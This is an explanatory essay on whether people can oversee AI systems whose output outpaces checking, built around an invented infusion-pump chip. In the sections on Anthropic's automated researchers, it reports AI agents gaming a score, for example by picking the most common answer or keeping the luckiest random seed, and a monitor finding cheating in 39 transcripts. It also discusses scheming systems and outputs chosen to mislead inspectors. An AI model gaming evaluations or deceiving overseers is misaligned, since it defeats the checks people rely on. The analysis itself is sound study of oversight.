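# Can people still oversee AI systems that work faster than they can check?

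## What are people asked to check, and what would make their oversight obsolete?

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to judge what the system produces and to stop it, correct it or reject its work. For most of the history of computing, people hardly needed a term for this because they wrote the programs and drew the circuits themselves. AI systems now write most of the new code at the leading AI laboratories and design parts of chips, often faster than anyone can read the results. A person usually still has to approve the work, but people disagree about how much assurance that approval provides.

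In an invented case, a medical supplier asks an AI system to design a chip to control infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. A few hours later the system delivers a complete blueprint, and six engineers must decide whether to have the chip made. They can study the blueprint, compare it with the order they wrote, and run any tests they choose, but a manufacturer is waiting for their answer.

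### From the specification to the chip

Until the very end, people can look only at descriptions of the chip, each more detailed and less readable than the last.

Work starts with the specification, the written statement of what the design must and must not do. The pump's specification might require the motor to stop once the patient has had the set dose. Chip companies add a security specification, which Dessouky, Gens and colleagues explain in *HardFails* (2019) typically lists what needs protecting, the ways to reach it and what an attacker could do. A nurse or a lawyer could read much of this, and the specification stage is the only one at which the pump's users can usefully look at anything.

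Engineers then describe the chip's logic in hardware description code, a program-like text also called RTL (register-transfer level). A specialist can read it line by line and simulate it. But according to Dessouky and colleagues, the average module has several hundred lines, a whole system on a chip has up to 100,000, and some designs have millions.

After that, engineers inspect the design mostly through software. One program turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Others place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, the geometric drawing of the chip. At most companies, according to IEEE's *IC Design*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, one group of engineers handles the specification and the code, and another handles everything from the netlist to the layout. A chip can hold tens of billions of elements, so the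 second group uses tools to simulate electrical behaviour, check the layout against design rules, and prove that the netlist is logically equivalent to the code. Engineers then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory needs the geometry but little of the reasoning behind it. Engineers test the first chips that come back, fix any problems they find and repeat the process. The hospital receives the finished chip in a sealed package with metal pins.

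People with access to a finished chip can still examine it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) groups methods of detecting tampering into physical imaging, layout and design checks, sensors built into the chip, and electrical screening. These methods differ in cost, the access they require and where they fit in the supply chain. For Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, researchers compared construction plans with electron microscope images of real chips, using an algorithm to search for differences. They detected the deviations in 37 of 40 cases.

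That is a good result, but it only checks the factory's work. The construction plans served as the trusted reference, a version of the design that people know to be good and can compare another against. Six engineers with a new blueprint from an AI have no such reference. If the blueprint is bad, a chip that reproduces it perfectly will still pass. Likewise, if the code has a fault, a netlist proven to match it has the same fault. The engineers most need to compare the specification with the code, and no tool can do that unaided while the specification is in English.

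### Review, verification, audit, understanding

"Checking the blueprint" could mean several different jobs.

Review means reading or inspecting work before accepting it. Suppose the pump chip's design runs to 100,000 lines and a careful engineer reads 200 lines an hour (an assumed pace, and hard to keep up all day). One reader would need 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks, to check a design that took the AI an afternoon. Six readers could split the code and finish in roughly two weeks, but none of them would have read all of it. Dessouky and colleagues point out that a bug in one module may cause harm through information that flows across several others, and that tracing these flows by hand is cumbersome and unreliable.

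Verification is establishing, by any method, that the work meets a stated requirement. Reading can count, but engineers more often simulate the design on chosen inputs or use formal verification, proving by computer that the design has a stated property in every case the model covers. Verification takes about half of project time, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry. It covers only the requirements that have been stated. Proving that the motor stops at the set dose doesn't show whether the chip also accepts a command that nobody ordered. To check for that, somebody has to think of the requirement first and write it in a form the tools can handle.

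In an audit, someone other than the makers examines the work or how it was made. The pump chip's auditor might never open the code but could still ask useful questions, such as which simulations failed, who looked into the failures, and whether anyone loosened the specification halfway through.

Understanding is different again, because it is a fact about the engineers, who can produce a flawless chip without knowing how it works. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose to test for it directly. The people responsible for a piece of AI research would explain it to independent auditors without AI help, much as in a thesis defence, and work on it would stop if they could not. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. That seems too strong for the pump, because a proof that the motor stops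 at the set dose holds whether or not any of the six engineers could explain the circuit. But if the engineers don't understand the design, their approval is no evidence for any property they didn't have proved.

### Accidents, side effects and hidden features

How hard the job is depends a great deal on how the flaw got there.

Some flaws are accidental. Dessouky and colleagues trace hardware vulnerabilities to wrong or ambiguous security specifications, design mistakes, and faulty implementation, including errors introduced when software translates the code into gates. Mell and Bojanova (2024), in *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, note that it is not unusual for delivered software to have up to 25 bugs per thousand lines. At that rate the pump chip would have 2,500, though the rate is a high-end figure and comes from software. Nobody has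 hidden these flaws, so broad testing works, and a random sample of the code gives reviewers a fair idea of the rest.

An AI system can also produce a flaw by doing too well at the task it was set. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes negative side effects using the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its objective didn't mention the vase. In reward hacking, a related problem, the system meets the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Suppose the supplier asked for the smallest chip that passes a given set of tests, and the AI saved space by leaving out a self-check that every earlier pump had but nobody thought to write down. The chip would pass every test, and rerunning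 the tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the AI optimised the design to pass them. The reviewer has to examine the order instead of the design and look for requirements that were left out.

Reviewers may also have to look for hidden features, which are behaviours present in a design but absent from its specification and unknown to its users. A hidden feature may be an accident, such as a test mode that someone forgot to remove. One put into a chip with harmful intent is called a hardware trojan, and in that case the reviewer is working against an attacker. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, notes that an attacker needs only one security hole, while the person verifying has to make sure that there are none.

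Suppose the pump chip has 300 modules and the engineers have time to read 30, picked at random. If 15 modules contain accidental flaws, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 80 percent, and finding it would warn the team about the rest. If a single module contains a hidden feature, the chance that the sample includes it is 10 percent. Both figures assume that a reader who opens the right module recognises the problem, which is generous, especially for a feature meant to escape notice. The chance of finding the hidden feature falls below 10 percent if whoever planted it can guess which modules the engineers tend to read and avoid them.

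### Why a mistake in silicon is expensive

A software company that ships a bad program can usually send out a corrected one, but Mell and Bojanova observe that many hardware bugs are hard-coded onto silicon. Dessouky and colleagues add that software errors typically cause a crash, which triggers fallback routines that protect the other programs on the machine, while hardware bugs have no such protection. Once a chip is in the field, its maker can patch around the fault, if possible, or recall the product.

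In November 2026 Intel documented a flaw in Hyper-Threading, the feature that lets one processor core work on two streams of instructions at once. The flaw affects three processor generations, and Intel does not plan to revise the silicon for any of them, according to TechSpot's *Intel confirms Hyper-Threading flaw affecting three CPU generations* (2026). A firmware update may reduce the problem. Nvidia caught a flaw in its Blackwell AI chips before mass production but still had to change the mask, the stencil the factory uses to print the circuit. According to heise online's October 2024 news report *Blackwell*, the error had threatened a delay of months. Like Intel's chips, the Blackwell chips worked, but the factory was getting too few good ones.

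Even people rarely get a chip design right the first time. In the post announcing its survey, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Siemens reported that only 5 percent of respondents on chip projects had a design ready for production at the first attempt, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens does not name a cause, and the respondents worked disproportionately on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to build. Most of these faults are found because something doesn't work. But a hidden feature may never interfere with the pump's ordinary running, so the usual rounds of making, testing and fixing could miss it.

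### Too much, too hard, or no longer needed

People who say that AI will make human oversight obsolete may mean that reviewers can't keep up with the volume of work, that they can't understand the work, or that nobody needs them any more. It is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

Volume and content are separate troubles, at least to begin with. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists them separately, as the high cost of having people evaluate an AI system frequently and the inherent complexity of what the system does. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output passes beyond what experts can understand. The pump team, as described so far, has a volume problem: any of the six could make sense of any one module, and what they lack is 500 hours. They would have a content problem if they could read every line and still not say why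 the arrangement worked. (The two do blur, since difficult material often shows up first as slow reading.)

Neither problem shows that people are no longer needed. If the engineers can't finish reading the blueprint, or can't follow it, they don't know whether the chip is safe. That is a reason to delay the chip, order a simpler one, or find another way to check it. The chip needs checking because a patient depends on the pump, and that remains true when the engineers can't check the blueprint.

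When a check stops working, that is a good reason to drop it, but not a reason to let the work go ahead with no other check in its place. If an engineer signs off on code for a hospital after reading only a tenth of it, the signature is worth nothing as a check and might even do harm by reassuring the hospital.

Chip design has already made one kind of human checking obsolete. Until the mid-1970s, engineers drew the logic diagrams and decided by hand where each gate went. They wanted to stop because larger chips made this work impractically slow and error-prone, and today nobody goes through the gates one at a time. Engineers can safely use a netlist, the list of gates and their connections, that no person has read because they have a proof that it is equivalent to the code.

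Replacing the six engineers on the same terms would require something else that catches accidents, side effects and hidden features at least as well as they do, and evidence of this from a source other than the AI that drew the blueprint. This is much harder than showing that two descriptions of a circuit are equivalent, which has an exact definition, because people would first have to define "safe for the patient". They would still have to decide what the pump ought to do, even if every later check ran without them.

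### Where the term "scalable oversight" comes from

Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems. It started out meaning something narrower.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described a case in which people can judge an AI system's work but don't have time to check all of it. Their cleaning robot should aim for whatever would satisfy a user who had spent hours inspecting the office. The user can tell a clean office from a dirty one, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. These signals then diverge from the real aim. One remedy they suggested was to show the system its true reward on only a small share of its attempts (10 percent in a proposed first experiment) but judge it on all of them, so that it learns which of the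 quicker signals to rely on the rest of the time.

By 2022 the emphasis had moved to the ability of AI systems. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. No AI system broadly exceeded human abilities at the time, so they used a stand-in called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. In sandwiching, researchers choose a task where the model knows more than the participants but less than an expert. The participants do the task as well as they can with the model's help, and an expert judges the results only at the end.

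Their two tests match the pump team's two problems. One used exam questions that required specialist knowledge the participants lacked. The other set a five-minute limit for questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In both, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. The experiment had only five participants and 100 questions for each task, and the results leave out one person per task who did too well without help to count as a non-expert. The assistant made mistakes, but nobody had set it up to mislead people. Bowman and colleagues also relaxed Cotra's design by scoring answers against a key instead of using live experts, and the engineers with the pump blueprint don't have such a key.

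## When is checking a piece of work easier than producing it?

Scalable oversight can work only if people can judge work they could not have done themselves. CeSIA says this requires that checking an answer be easier than producing it, and preferably that the task can be split into smaller parts. Many people who expect human oversight to survive rely on the same idea. They think that even if AI systems produce things no person could, people will still recognise a good result and can therefore accept the good work and send back the rest.

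Some everyday checks are easy because other people have already done the checking. CeSIA's examples of checking being easier than producing include reading a football scoreboard, which is easier than playing well, and comparing phones by their user reviews, which is easier than designing a phone. The scoreboard relies on a referee who applied the rules, and the reviews rely on thousands of buyers who used the phone for months. The six engineers who must approve the infusion pump's chip have no earlier checks like these to rely on.

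### Sudoku, P and NP

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding it, and Sudoku illustrates it. A person can check a completed grid in a few minutes by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Filling in the grid can take an evening of trial and error, and the difference grows on larger grids.

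P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question "does this grid have a solution?", the certificate is the completed grid. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that for some problems checking a certificate is fast but finding the answer is not.

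*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that the P ≠ NP conjecture doesn't show that checking is easier than making in general. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture is that some of these problems are hard to solve, which leaves open whether reviewing a chip is easy.

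Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem, which is outside NP. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, and one line is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts, so there is no general way to check.

Several commenters objected that the comparison is unfair, because the maker picks one easy program while the checker has to cope with any program. A customer who ordered a program that halts could reject anything that didn't obviously halt, or demand evidence that it does. One commenter proposed a different example. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recognising from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard. Checking becomes easy again if the maker also hands over the two primes.

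Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato's *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* gives a similar theorem for programs, making precise the belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that somebody supplies. So the engineers would be much better off refusing any blueprint that came without evidence they could check.

That only helps if such evidence exists. NP guarantees a certificate for "yes" and promises nothing for "no". If the question is whether the pump's chip has a hidden feature, a "yes" has an excellent certificate, namely the feature. A "no" has nothing comparable. (Another commenter made this point about a plan that might contain a concealed message, and placed the problem nearer to co-NP, the class in which the "no" answers have the certificates. The question there was whether the plan is clean, so a "no" means that somebody has found the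 message.)

The analogy also holds only if everyone agrees on what counts as a solution. The rules of Sudoku can be stated in one sentence, but the engineers still have no exact definition of "safe for the patient".

### A result that a student can check

The best recent example of work that is hard to produce and easy to check comes from mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture in algebraic geometry. He announced in July 2026 that the conjecture was false, in a post on X that Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* calls very casual.

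The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. At every point, mathematicians can calculate the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or squashes a tiny volume there. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near it, so no two inputs close to that point give the same output. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are.

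The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three others:

- A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two checks confirm that this refutes the conjecture. The first is that the determinant equals −2 at every point, which ordinary algebra software can compute. *Jacobian conjecture solution* (2026), a blog post, gives a short script for verifying the example. The second is that different inputs give the same output. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), which a student can confirm by hand. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then A is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. B is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8, which is 0, and C is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, also 0.

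Finding the map was harder, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, so its Jacobian determinant could have terms up to degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, but the three polynomials together have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao calls the verification "extremely quick" and thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find such a map.

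People can accept this result without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, because Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed it with a proof checker. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement. This case strongly supports the view that people can oversee work they could never have done.

It was also an unusually favourable case, because the conjecture was an exact statement about every map of a certain kind, so a single exception was enough to refute it. If the conjecture had been true, no number of examples would have proved it.

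Understanding the result took longer than checking it. Tao's post gives an explanation that other mathematicians worked out afterward, which starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial while the product of the other two is the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same cubic. But inputs close to each other give different cubics, as long as the root of the linear polynomial differs from the roots of the quadratic. The map is therefore reversible locally but not overall. The last step is to restrict the inputs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and one particular slice happens to work. Tao can verify that step by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

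### One demonstration or every case

The engineers can show that the pump's chip is able to do something by making it do it once. For example, if the chip is supposed to start the motor when a nurse presses a button, someone can press the button and see whether the motor starts. Confirming a flaw that someone else has found is just as simple, given instructions for reproducing it.

Showing that the chip never does something requires ruling out every case. This applies to checking for hidden features and also to checking most of the requirements that protect the patient, such as "The motor always stops at the set dose."

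Suppose the chip accepts 64-bit commands and the engineers decide to try all of them. There are 2⁶⁴ possible commands, or about 18.4 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, they would need about 585 years.

A million testing machines could cut the time from 585 years to about five hours. But chips have memory, and the response to one command may depend on the command before it. Testing all 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of commands would take the same million machines about 11 quadrillion years.

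Engineers rely on chosen inputs and formal verification instead of testing this way. But the calculation explains why a long record of passed tests can't show that a chip has no unwanted behaviour.

A designer doesn't have the same burden, because they can stick to simple arrangements that are known to work. Reviewers can sometimes gain the same advantage by restricting what they accept. One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that most websites don't let users enter plain HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler format or a visual editor instead. The pump's engineers could likewise insist on a smaller, simpler chip, though it might cost more or run more slowly.

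### What Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth disagree about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people won't be able to check the AI outputs that matter most. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky assumes that an AI system smarter than people in some field will consider options they would never think of, so they can't go through the alternatives themselves. They also can't work out the consequences of its output by inspecting it, because the output takes effect in the real world, which nobody fully understands. To be useful, the output must draw on knowledge that people lack. If people could foresee every effect of a plan, Yudkowsky argues, the system that made it would be much weaker than they are in that field. And a system that understands its situation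 can choose outputs that mislead whoever inspects them.

Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a single act large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He holds that if an AI's output could achieve this, people could not check it before acting on it.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about knowledge, and the Jacobian counterexample shows that this premise doesn't hold in every case. Mathematicians had failed to find such a map, yet a student can check the counterexample. But the student only has to check two exact properties, while Yudkowsky is talking about all the results of carrying out a plan in the world. *AGI Ruin* compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who couldn't tell from it why the air comes out cold. They could switch the machine on and feel the cold air, but that wouldn't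 tell them whether it was leaking something poisonous. And Yudkowsky doesn't think people will get to test a pivotal act by trying it, because a failure would kill them.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim about checking is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", on the grounds that checking work is much easier than producing it in practically every field of research and development. The post offers little support for this, and Christiano says up front that it gives no arguments for most of its disagreements.

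But Christiano also disputes what people would have to check, arguing that no single act needs to be pivotal. AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research or by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat, and Christiano expects them to become useful for such work before they become catastrophically dangerous. People could test and correct many of these contributions. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether people would have to check one irreversible plan or many smaller pieces of work.

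People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, but Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that this may not happen with alignment, because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it. This weakens the appeal to experience. Checking is easy in ordinary research in large part because bad work eventually fails when someone uses it, so that experience is a poor guide when the failure comes too late to fix.

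The commenters on Wentworth's post argued at length about how good a check has to be. The sceptical side said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that the same is true of catching fraud. The other side replied that people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate work to AI.

Both positions are reasonable for different kinds of work. Reviewers who catch nine flawed research ideas out of ten are doing well if other people will test the ideas that pass. But if the pump's chip has ten serious flaws and the engineers have a 90 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, they have about a 35 percent chance of catching all ten.

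The optimists in the same discussion also answered that the idea could be applied a second time. Telling whether code has a security hole is hard, but confirming a correct claim that it has one is usually easy, so AI systems could look for the holes and people could confirm them. One optimist had looked at entries from a contest for malicious code that appears innocent, and said that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. A sceptic answered that people would mostly fail to notice the cases they couldn't follow, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Another commenter asked what happens after the last reported hole has been fixed. The engineers then need to know that no holes remain, and an empty report from the AI system helps only if they have grounds to trust the system.

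Wentworth later saw this as the main source of disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and that adopting this one belief would bring most of Wentworth's other views about AI into line with Christiano's.

### Judging the work and judging how it was made

People rarely judge a piece of work by examining it alone. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the result, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader could judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by looking into the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it.

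Most real judgments rely on both the work itself and what we know about whoever produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect probably couldn't invent a story that good. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. In another example, a manager's code review can catch honest mistakes but not bugs an employee hides on purpose. The review can still be adequate if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any.

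This matters for Christiano's appeal to experience, because researchers who find a colleague's work easy to check usually also know that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get with AI systems, in which case people would have to examine the work itself more thoroughly. Engineers who could safely skim a trusted colleague's blueprint might have to read an AI system's blueprint line by line.

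Researchers can look for evidence about how a system produces its work. Suppose people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. Carlsmith suggests training a system on the first level and testing it on the second, as evidence of how it might do on the third. Researchers can also try to examine a system's internal workings to learn its aims. Carlsmith warns that a scheming system, one that works against its overseers in pursuit of power, could interfere with both kinds of evidence. The physics method wouldn't work on such a system at all.

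Carlsmith also thinks that the difficulty of checking varies by field. Checking is easiest where progress means improving a number. In ordinary science the questions are vaguer, but researchers can check their answers with experiments and mathematics, and they have a fairly strong record of agreeing on what is good. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to rely on reasoning, and their record of agreement is much weaker. The pump's chip needs all three kinds of checking. Engineers can measure its size and test its behaviour, but they have to think through whether the specification covers everything a patient needs.

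Checking can fail for work in the hardest category even if the AI system isn't hostile and nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They say AI systems doing this research would make systematic errors that people failed to detect, which could lead to a convincing safety assessment of a dangerous system. This is an argument about what could happen rather than a measurement.

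### Nine AI agents and one number

Anthropic tried handing research to AI systems in a case where checking should be easy. The company says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) that it chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success.

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The teacher might label which of two chatbot replies is better, making mistakes along the way, and the student learns from those labels. Anthropic's measure was the performance gap recovered:

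(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scored 60 percent and a student trained on correct labels scored 80, a student that scored 70 would have recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They had recovered 97 percent after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

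In the technical report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This supports Christiano's view, though it is their own impression and the problem had an unusually clear score.

However, the score wasn't enough by itself, because the agents found ways to raise it without solving the problem. On a set of maths tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues didn't predict any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones when they tried to patch the set-up. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Wen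 and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations, so people still have to do the hard part of the checking, but at an earlier stage.

Anthropic then tried the agents' methods on other tasks. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding, still double what the human-tuned methods had recovered. The second-best recovered 75 percent in maths but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

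That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 97 percent method may never have been tried in production. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested there as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78 percent on the original chat task. They also suspect that they applied the idea poorly. Even so, the tested method's score on the chat task did not predict its failure in production.

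A follow-up in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had better results. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, the agents tried to improve results on three to five public tests, and the researchers kept another test hidden from them. The best methods improved results on the hidden test for all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's work closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 percent.

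The tasks weren't the same as in April, so the two experiments don't show exactly why the results differed. But Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked against only one test, their results didn't carry over. The researchers also checked the process more closely. The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning, so each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw the result. An AI monitor read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39.

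Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, which they measured with three standard tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the methods it accepted may have damaged other important abilities that nobody measured.

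## How much of a chip do AI systems now design, and what do people check?

A chip must compute the right results, run fast enough, fit in a small area and use little power. Engineers check each of these differently, so chip design has no single score like the one Anthropic gave its nine agents. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, dreams of telling an AI model to design a new graphics chip and then going skiing for a couple of days while it works, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Nvidia can't do this yet, but in 2026 several companies announced that AI systems had designed all or part of a chip. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

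### A processor core from 219 words

Verkor, a startup, had its AI agent Design Conductor build a complete processor core, the part of a chip that carries out a program's instructions. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, report that people wrote only a 219-word requirements document. The document specified a simple core, VerCore, that would run a basic version of RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. Within 12 hours the agent had taken several versions of the core from hardware description code to layout.

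The agent began by writing a design proposal, which sub-agents of the same system reviewed. One sub-agent counted two major concerns about the multiplier but approved it "with minor concerns." The agent then wrote the modules, each with its own test program, and fixed each module until it passed its test.

The most informative check used Spike, an existing simulator of RISC-V processors that Verkor had given the agent. The agent ran the same programs on VerCore and Spike and compared what each wrote to memory and to its registers, the small slots where a processor keeps the numbers it is working on. In one run, the third number VerCore wrote to a register was wrong. The agent traced the fault by comparing the two records. When the program jumped to a new place, VerCore had carried out an instruction it had already fetched from the old place instead of discarding it.

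Spike was written independently of VerCore, from a public standard, so it is a trusted reference for what the core computes. The six engineers with the infusion pump's blueprint have no such reference. But comparing VerCore with Spike checks only the programs the agent chose to run, and it doesn't check speed. The requirements document specified a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, and VerCore reached 1.48 GHz.

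Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* notes that nobody has manufactured VerCore. Its clock rate was calculated for an academic model of a factory process, not for a real production line. The article also reports Verkor's estimate that five to ten human experts would still have to guide the system towards a production-ready chip.

Krishna and colleagues still want experienced architects involved, partly because the agent sometimes reasoned about hardware code as if its lines ran one after another, as they do in software. It once concluded that fewer dependent lines would make the circuit faster. Timing reports from the design tools exposed such mistakes, but the tools couldn't make up for missing requirements. When the requirements document set no limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly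 slower processor.

Some people in the industry objected that the underlying AI models may have seen open RISC-V designs in training. Verkor acknowledges this in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes how a newer version of the agent spent about 80 hours building a less familiar design, an accelerator for a compression method used in running AI models. If the agent borrowed from existing cores, VerCore is a smaller achievement but probably a safer design, since other people had already tested the borrowed parts.

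*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes one of VerCore's predecessors, a RISC-V processor that a program generated in less than five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The processor ran Linux and was about as fast as an Intel 80486SX. The paper counts eliminating manual verification as a benefit, but without that check the choice of examples matters much more, because the program worked only from them.

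Researchers led by Hammond Pearce at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, designed a chip called QTcore-C1 in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 and had it manufactured. Tom's Hardware overlooked this chip when it wrote that no AI-designed chip existed in physical form, although one of its earlier articles had featured a video of QTcore-C1 running a Christmas light show.

### Redwood, from two architects and one AI system

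Architect Labs, another startup, says its AI system designed an entire AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI models. The Chinese-language financial news site 华尔街见闻 published the company's account in *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* ("A chip designed entirely by AI, a world first!"). Two human architects wrote a high-level specification of the accelerator, Redwood, which is meant for robots, drones and similar devices. In less than two weeks, the system generated the hardware code, the test environment, the formal proofs and the software that controls the hardware. Architect Labs says nobody intervened below the level of the specification.

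The company then loaded a small version of the design onto an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. This version ran language models with billions of parameters, and the company demonstrated it live at a chip design conference. The test is better evidence than simulation alone because the design had to work with real memory and timing. But despite the headline, Redwood has not been manufactured as a chip. Its claimed performance, 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano at 1.9 times lower power, is projected from the FPGA measurements and assumes Redwood would be made with a Samsung manufacturing process.

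Architect Labs also claims "zero defects" between simulation and the first version on the FPGA, and more than 95 percent code and functional coverage for every block. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that runs during testing. If the pump's chip had 95 percent code coverage, up to 5,000 of its 100,000 lines might never have run in any test. A line can also run and give a wrong result that the tests don't check for.

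Functional coverage is the share of listed situations, such as "a new command arrives while the motor is stopping", that the tests have exercised. A high figure is reassuring if the list is good. At Redwood, the AI system generated the test environment as well as the design, so the figure is little evidence of how the design handles situations the system left out.

### When the design and its tests share a source

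A test checks whether a design does what somebody thinks it should do. Chip companies often have one engineer write a module and another write its tests, each working from the specification. If they understand a requirement differently, a test fails and they have to find out who is right.

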